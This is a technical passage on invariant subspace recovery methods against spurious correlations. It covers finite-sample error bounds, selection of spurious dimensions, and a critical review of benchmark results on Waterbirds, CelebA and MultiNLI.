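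For time series, Flumian and colleagues call the division into intervals crucial and recommend splitting the series where the quantities of interest differ most. Splitting by date is safer than clustering, provided the invariant features do not drift over time.

Missing environment labels are easier to handle than misleading ones, because the learner can estimate the subspace from the labelled examples alone. Wang and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. The background serves as the environment. For networks trained with ERM, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 62.9%. ISR-Mean raised it to 76.1% with all the environment labels and to 73.4% with a random tenth of them.

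## Finite samples and experiments

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the learner knows every class mean and class covariance exactly. With finite data it has only estimates, so eigenvalues that should be zero usually come out slightly different from zero, and the eigenvectors tilt away from the invariant directions. The size of the tilt depends on how large the estimation errors are relative to the smallest truly nonzero eigenvalue.

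### Errors in means and covariances

If an environment has n positive examples, their sample mean has covariance Σ_e/n, so its expected squared distance from the true class mean is tr(Σ_e)/n. In environment 1 of the running example, the trace is 4, so 100 examples give a typical error of 0.2. The error falls as 1/√n and grows with the number of input dimensions, since each dimension adds its variance to the trace.

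For Gaussian data, the estimated variance along one fixed direction has a relative standard error of about √(2/n), or 14% with 100 examples. ISR-Cov needs the whole matrix, and the largest error over all directions is of order

s²(√(d/n) + d/n)

where s² is the largest class variance along any direction. This error is small only if n is much larger than d. ISR-Cov then subtracts one estimated matrix from another, which combines the errors of both while leaving only the difference between the true covariances.

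### Why the eigenvalue gap matters

Let D be the matrix that the method decomposes, which is C for ISR-Mean and ΔΣ for ISR-Cov. Let D̂ be its estimate, and let γ be the smallest absolute value among the nonzero eigenvalues of D. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on perturbed matrices, limits the largest angle θ between the true invariant subspace and the estimated one:

sin θ ≤ 2‖D̂ − D‖/γ

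Here ‖D̂ − D‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error matrix.

The proof is short. Take a true invariant direction v of length one, and an eigenvector ŵ of D̂ that the method discards, with eigenvalue λ̂. Since Dv = 0,

λ̂ŵᵀv = ŵᵀD̂v = ŵᵀ(D̂ − D)v

so the overlap between v and ŵ is at most ‖D̂ − D‖/|λ̂|. The same argument covers all the discarded eigenvectors together. Noise moves each eigenvalue by at most ‖D̂ − D‖, so if this error is below γ/2, every discarded eigenvalue is still larger than γ/2 in absolute value, which gives the factor of 2. If the error is above γ/2, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the theorem tells us nothing.

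The bound holds for any error matrix, so it can be very pessimistic. For ISR-Mean in the running example, with 10,000 positive examples per environment, it allows sin θ to be as large as about 0.36. A direct calculation gives a much smaller typical value. When d_c = 1 and the noise is small, the mean squared tilt is approximately

(s_c²/n) Σ_j 1/(Eλ_j)

where s_c² is the class variance along the invariant direction and the sum runs over the positive eigenvalues of C. With the eigenvalues 1.91 and 0.31, this equals 1.25/n. The typical tilt is therefore 0.011 with 10,000 examples and 0.11, or about 6 degrees, with 100. The smaller eigenvalue accounts for 86% of the squared tilt.

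In the earlier variant with a third spurious mean of (1.05, 1.05), the smallest positive eigenvalue is only 0.001. The same formula then gives 300/n, so the tilt is still about 14 degrees with 5,000 positive examples per environment.

Even a small tilt removes the guarantee that the classifier will withstand shifts of any size. With 100 examples per environment, ISR-Mean might return (1, 0.06, 0.09) instead of (1, 0, 0), which extracts 1.06z_c + 0.06z_1 + 0.09z_2. In a new environment with spurious mean (−2, −2) and variance 1, the resulting classifier misclassifies 23.8% of examples instead of 15.9%. With spurious mean (−10, −10), it misclassifies 66%. The shift a classifier can tolerate is inversely proportional to the tilt, so tolerating a shift ten times as large requires a hundred times as many examples.

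Noise does not always show up in the eigenvalues. With only three environments, the smallest eigenvalue of C in the running example stays exactly zero, and the noise just tilts the plane through the class means. With more environments, the smallest eigenvalue has an expected value of about

s_c²(E − 1 − d_s)/(En)

again for d_c = 1. Adding the fourth environment, with spurious mean (0, 0), gives 0.0025 for 100 examples, against a smallest true eigenvalue of 0.43. This also helps to tell noise from a broken assumption. When the cows in the third country belonged to a larger breed, the smallest of the four-environment eigenvalues was 0.16, far more than sampling error would explain.

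### Two variances that are too close

ISR-Cov does about as well as ISR-Mean on the original running example. Its typical tilt is 1.25/√n using environments 1 and 2, whose spurious variances are 1 and 4, while ISR-Mean's is 1.12/√n using all three environments.

Now suppose that the variance in environment 2 is 1.2 instead of 4, and that each environment has 400 positive examples. The true difference between the class covariances is diag(0, −0.2, −0.2). The standard error of the difference in the variance of z_c is 0.1, and that of the difference in its covariance with z_1 is 0.074. Suppose these two errors come out at 0.1 and 0.07, which is nothing unusual, and that there are no other errors. The estimated ΔΣ has rows

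(0.10, 0.17, 0), (0.17, 0.04, 0), (0, 0, −0.20)

and eigenvalues 0.24, −0.10 and −0.20. ISR-Cov keeps the eigenvector for −0.10, which is proportional to (1, −1.19, 0) and extracts −0.19z_c − 1.19z_1. It has thrown away nearly all of the invariant feature and kept a spurious one. The resulting classifier errs on only 1.6% of examples in environment 1, so a learner who looked there would be pleased with it. If the spurious mean changes sign, it errs on 96.5%.

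For small errors, the typical tilt with these variances is about 14.5/√n. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 21,000 positive examples per environment, whereas variances of 1 and 4 need only about 160. Once the variances are close, halving their difference roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. Wang and colleagues designed the flag-mean version of ISR-Cov for such cases.

### Choosing the number of spurious dimensions

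Both algorithms need d_s, or equivalently d_c, to know how many eigenvectors to keep. In theory the learner can count the nonzero eigenvalues, but with a finite sample it has to decide which eigenvalues are large enough to treat as nonzero.

One way to set the threshold is to repeat the decomposition many times, each time shuffling the environment labels among the positive examples. Shuffling removes all real differences between environments, so the resulting eigenvalues reflect only noise. Eigenvalues of the original matrix that are clearly larger than these count as spurious dimensions. ISR-Mean needs at least d_s + 2 environments to show a gap between the spurious and noise eigenvalues, while ISR-Cov can show one with two environments. Neither method counts spurious features whose shift is too small to distinguish from noise.

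Choosing d_s by accuracy on held-out data fails if those data come from the training environments. The next table shows the average error in the running example when ISR-Mean removes different numbers of directions, starting with the one that has the largest eigenvalue. The last step uses squared loss, and the data are unlimited.

| Directions removed | Error, training environments | Error, reversed environments |
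|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 10.8% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 32.2% |
| 2 (correct) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |

Validation on the training environments would select 0, which means not using ISR. Removing one direction is hardly better than removing none, because ERM then relies more on the remaining spurious direction.

The validation data must therefore include cases where the spurious correlation fails. One option is to hold out a whole environment, which leaves one fewer for recovery. Another is to use *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of class and environment where the classifier does worst. This requires environment labels on the validation data and protects only against failures that appear in the known groups.

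A learner can also check whether the estimated subspace is stable. *Fisher-IRG* (2026), a study of invariant subspaces inside language and vision models, builds each subspace several times from independent samples and compares the results by Grassmann distance, which depends on the angles between two subspaces. This distance also depends on the dimension, so the study compares methods only at the same dimension, and we cannot choose d_s just by looking for the smallest distance. A stable subspace can also be wrong. In the running example, ISR-Mean with d_s = 1 and plenty of data would return nearly the same plane every time, and that plane contains a spurious direction.

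In their experiments, Wang and colleagues knew d_s in the synthetic tests. On the real datasets they set it to 1 for ISR-Mean and tuned it for ISR-Cov. (In one of the regression tests, Wang and colleagues also tuned how strongly to shrink the spurious directions, using validation performance.)

### The Linear Unit-Tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) proposes six small problems on which a method should be able to ignore spurious features. Three are basic, and the other three are "scrambled" versions in which a fixed random rotation mixes the inputs. As in the multi-class tests, the spurious features in the test data are randomly shuffled, and the benchmark is an oracle trained on data shuffled in the same way.

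Wang and colleagues used the four classification problems, with five invariant and five spurious features, 10,000 examples per environment and two to ten environments. They averaged the results over 50 random seeds.

Example 3 closely follows the Gaussian model. Every invariant feature has class means of ±0.1, while the spurious means are drawn from a standard normal distribution separately for each environment. In the experiments of Aubin and colleagues with three environments, ERM and IRMv1 both misclassified nearly half the test examples, while the oracle's error was 0.00. ISR-Mean matched the oracle with more than five environments, as Theorem 1 predicts for d_s = 5. In Example 3′, the variant with changing spurious variances, ISR-Cov matched the oracle with two or more environments. The other methods did about as well as they had on Example 3. Scrambling did not change these conclusions.

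Aubin and colleagues give 0.1 as the variance of the noise in Example 3, while Wang and colleagues give it as the standard deviation. The best invariant classifier would misclassify 24% of examples if 0.1 were the variance and 1.3% if it were the standard deviation, so the oracle's near-zero error is more consistent with a standard deviation of 0.1.

On that reading, sampling noise hardly matters in this test. Each environment has about 5,000 positive examples, so the error in each coordinate of a class mean is around 0.0014, while the spurious means typically differ by about 1. The results are good evidence for the number of environments in the theorems, but they provide little evidence about how well ISR works with small samples.

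Example 2 imitates the cows and camels. Both versions of ISR matched the oracle with only a few environments, even though d_s is again 5, because the means of the five background features change together. All five have mean 1 on grass and −1 on sand, and in the first three environments 95%, 97% and 99% of cows stand on grass. Among cows, the mean of the background features is therefore 0.90, 0.94 or 0.98 times the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). These points lie on one line, so two environments are enough to find its direction. The other four spurious directions are differences between background features. Their distribution is the same for cows and camels, so keeping them neither helps nor hurts a classifier.

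The within-class covariance also changes only along this line. Mixing grass and sand adds variance of 0.19, 0.12 and 0.04 in the three environments, so ISR-Cov can find the same direction.

With two environments, ISR-Mean has nine directions with eigenvalue zero and keeps five of them arbitrarily. The subspace it keeps and the invariant subspace are both five-dimensional and lie in the same nine-dimensional space, so they share at least one direction. The two animals are so well separated that one purely invariant direction is usually enough to tell them apart.

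Example 2 is hard for other methods because Aubin and colleagues multiply the animal features by 0.01, so a classifier needs very large weights to use them. With three environments, IRMv1 had errors of 43%, 50% and 42%. We would expect these errors after shuffling from a classifier that used only the background. ISR removes the background direction before fitting, so the classifier has no easy alternative to the animal features.

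The comparison may be slightly uneven, since Wang and colleagues give the scale as 0.02 and took the other methods' results from the earlier experiments. But a twofold difference in scale is unlikely to explain the difference between near-zero error and guessing.

### Trained neural networks

Wang and colleagues also applied ISR to the hidden-layer features of trained networks, on three datasets with two environments each.

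- *Waterbirds*, the bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds.
- *CelebA* has about 162,000 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the environment is the person's gender.
- *MultiNLI* consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or neither. The environment is the presence or absence of negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions.

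Each network was trained with ERM, reweighting, or GroupDRO. Reweighting gives more weight to examples from rare groups. GroupDRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, so it needs an environment label for every training example. After training, the classifier from ISR replaced the last layer of each network. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten seeds.

| Dataset | Training method | Original | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
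|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 84.4% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| MultiNLI | Reweighting | 64.7% | 67.9% | 66.3% |
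| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

The gains over ERM are large. ISR-Cov raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 33 points, but average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.1%, though the paper describes it as roughly unchanged. The gains over GroupDRO are small, at most 2.7 points. On Waterbirds, ISR-Mean made the GroupDRO network slightly worse, although the paper's text reports an improvement in every case.

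Differences of half a point are hard to interpret because the standard deviations across seeds are about as large. ISR starts from the same trained network as the original classifier, so one could compare the two seed by seed. *GRIT* (2025), which presents a method for learning from noisy pairs of examples, makes its own comparisons this way and treats a gain of 1.3 points as unproven because the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.0.

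When all the training data have environment labels, training with GroupDRO still works better than applying ISR to an ERM network. On Waterbirds, for example, GroupDRO alone reached 90.8%, against 82.5% for ERM with ISR-Cov. But ISR takes little computation and can work with fewer labels. With environment labels for half of the Waterbirds training images, ISR-Cov still brought an ERM network to 80.9%. That result relied on somewhat more label information, since Wang and colleagues reused the hyperparameters from the experiment with full labels. They had also chosen when to stop training each network by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

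### How far the theory explains these results

With two environments, ISR-Mean can remove only one direction, so Theorem 1 applies only if the features have a single spurious dimension. A ResNet-50, the image network used here, has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, and nothing ensures that a change of background moves them along one line. ISR-Cov could remove more than one direction, and the number was chosen by tuning. This may partly explain why it did better on the ERM networks.

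The samples can also be very small. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water in the training set. If ISR uses the waterbird class, it estimates one of the two class means from only 56 images. Suppose the features have 100 dimensions, each with class variance 1, and the background shifts the class mean by a distance of 3. The error in a mean of 56 images would typically have length √(100/56) ≈ 1.3, so the estimated spurious direction would be off by about 24 degrees. With the 184 landbirds, it would be off by about 14 degrees.

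Small samples affect covariance estimates more than mean estimates. A covariance matrix estimated from 56 images has rank at most 55, so it would show no variance in at least 45 of the 100 dimensions. ISR-Cov would detect a change in variance there even if the background had no effect.

To make the problem manageable, Wang and colleagues first used PCA to reduce the dimension of the features. They justify this by noting that the features lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace. This is risky because ordinary PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, whether or not they are invariant. In Example 2, where the animal features are a hundred times smaller than the background features, it would drop the features the classifier needs.

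Neither Theorem 1 nor Theorem 2 covers the combined procedure of PCA, tuning and shrinking. The eigenvalues would help connect the results to the theory, but Wang and colleagues publish only accuracies for these networks. The theory behind *GRIT* also depends on a smallest eigenvalue, and *GRIT* states that its experiments do not measure it.

The main table also does not show how much of the gain comes from refitting the last layer rather than from removing directions. A test with CLIP, a vision model pretrained on a large collection of captioned images, separates these effects more cleanly. It compares ISR with linear probing, which also fits a new last layer but keeps all directions. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

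| Fitting method | Linear probing | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.0% | 71.8% | 55.8% |
| Reweighting | 82.5% | 85.1% | 83.3% |

With ERM, using ISR-Mean to remove one direction raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points and average accuracy from 76.4% to 90.3%. Here ISR-Mean did much better than ISR-Cov, the reverse of the result on the ERM-trained ResNet. Whether class means or covariances are more useful evidently depends on the network, and a learner with group labels for validation can try both methods.

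### Newer comparisons

More recent papers report baseline results similar to those in these experiments. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports GroupDRO worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, both within a point of the figures above. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9% for ERM on Waterbirds, so the starting point of 62.9% was not unusually weak. The figures for ISR come from its developers.

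The 2025 paper also reports 79.1% for LfF, a method that gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. LfF uses no environment labels, yet its result lies between those of ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov with full labels. The numbers come from different training runs, so a gap of three points either way means little, but they suggest that ISR does not use environment labels especially efficiently on Waterbirds.

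The same paper tests a harder version, Waterbirds-100%, in which every training image has the background that matches its bird. ERM's worst-group accuracy falls to 46.4% and LfF's to 61.5%. ISR cannot be applied to this version if the backgrounds are the environments, because each class appears in only one environment and its mean and covariance cannot be compared across environments.
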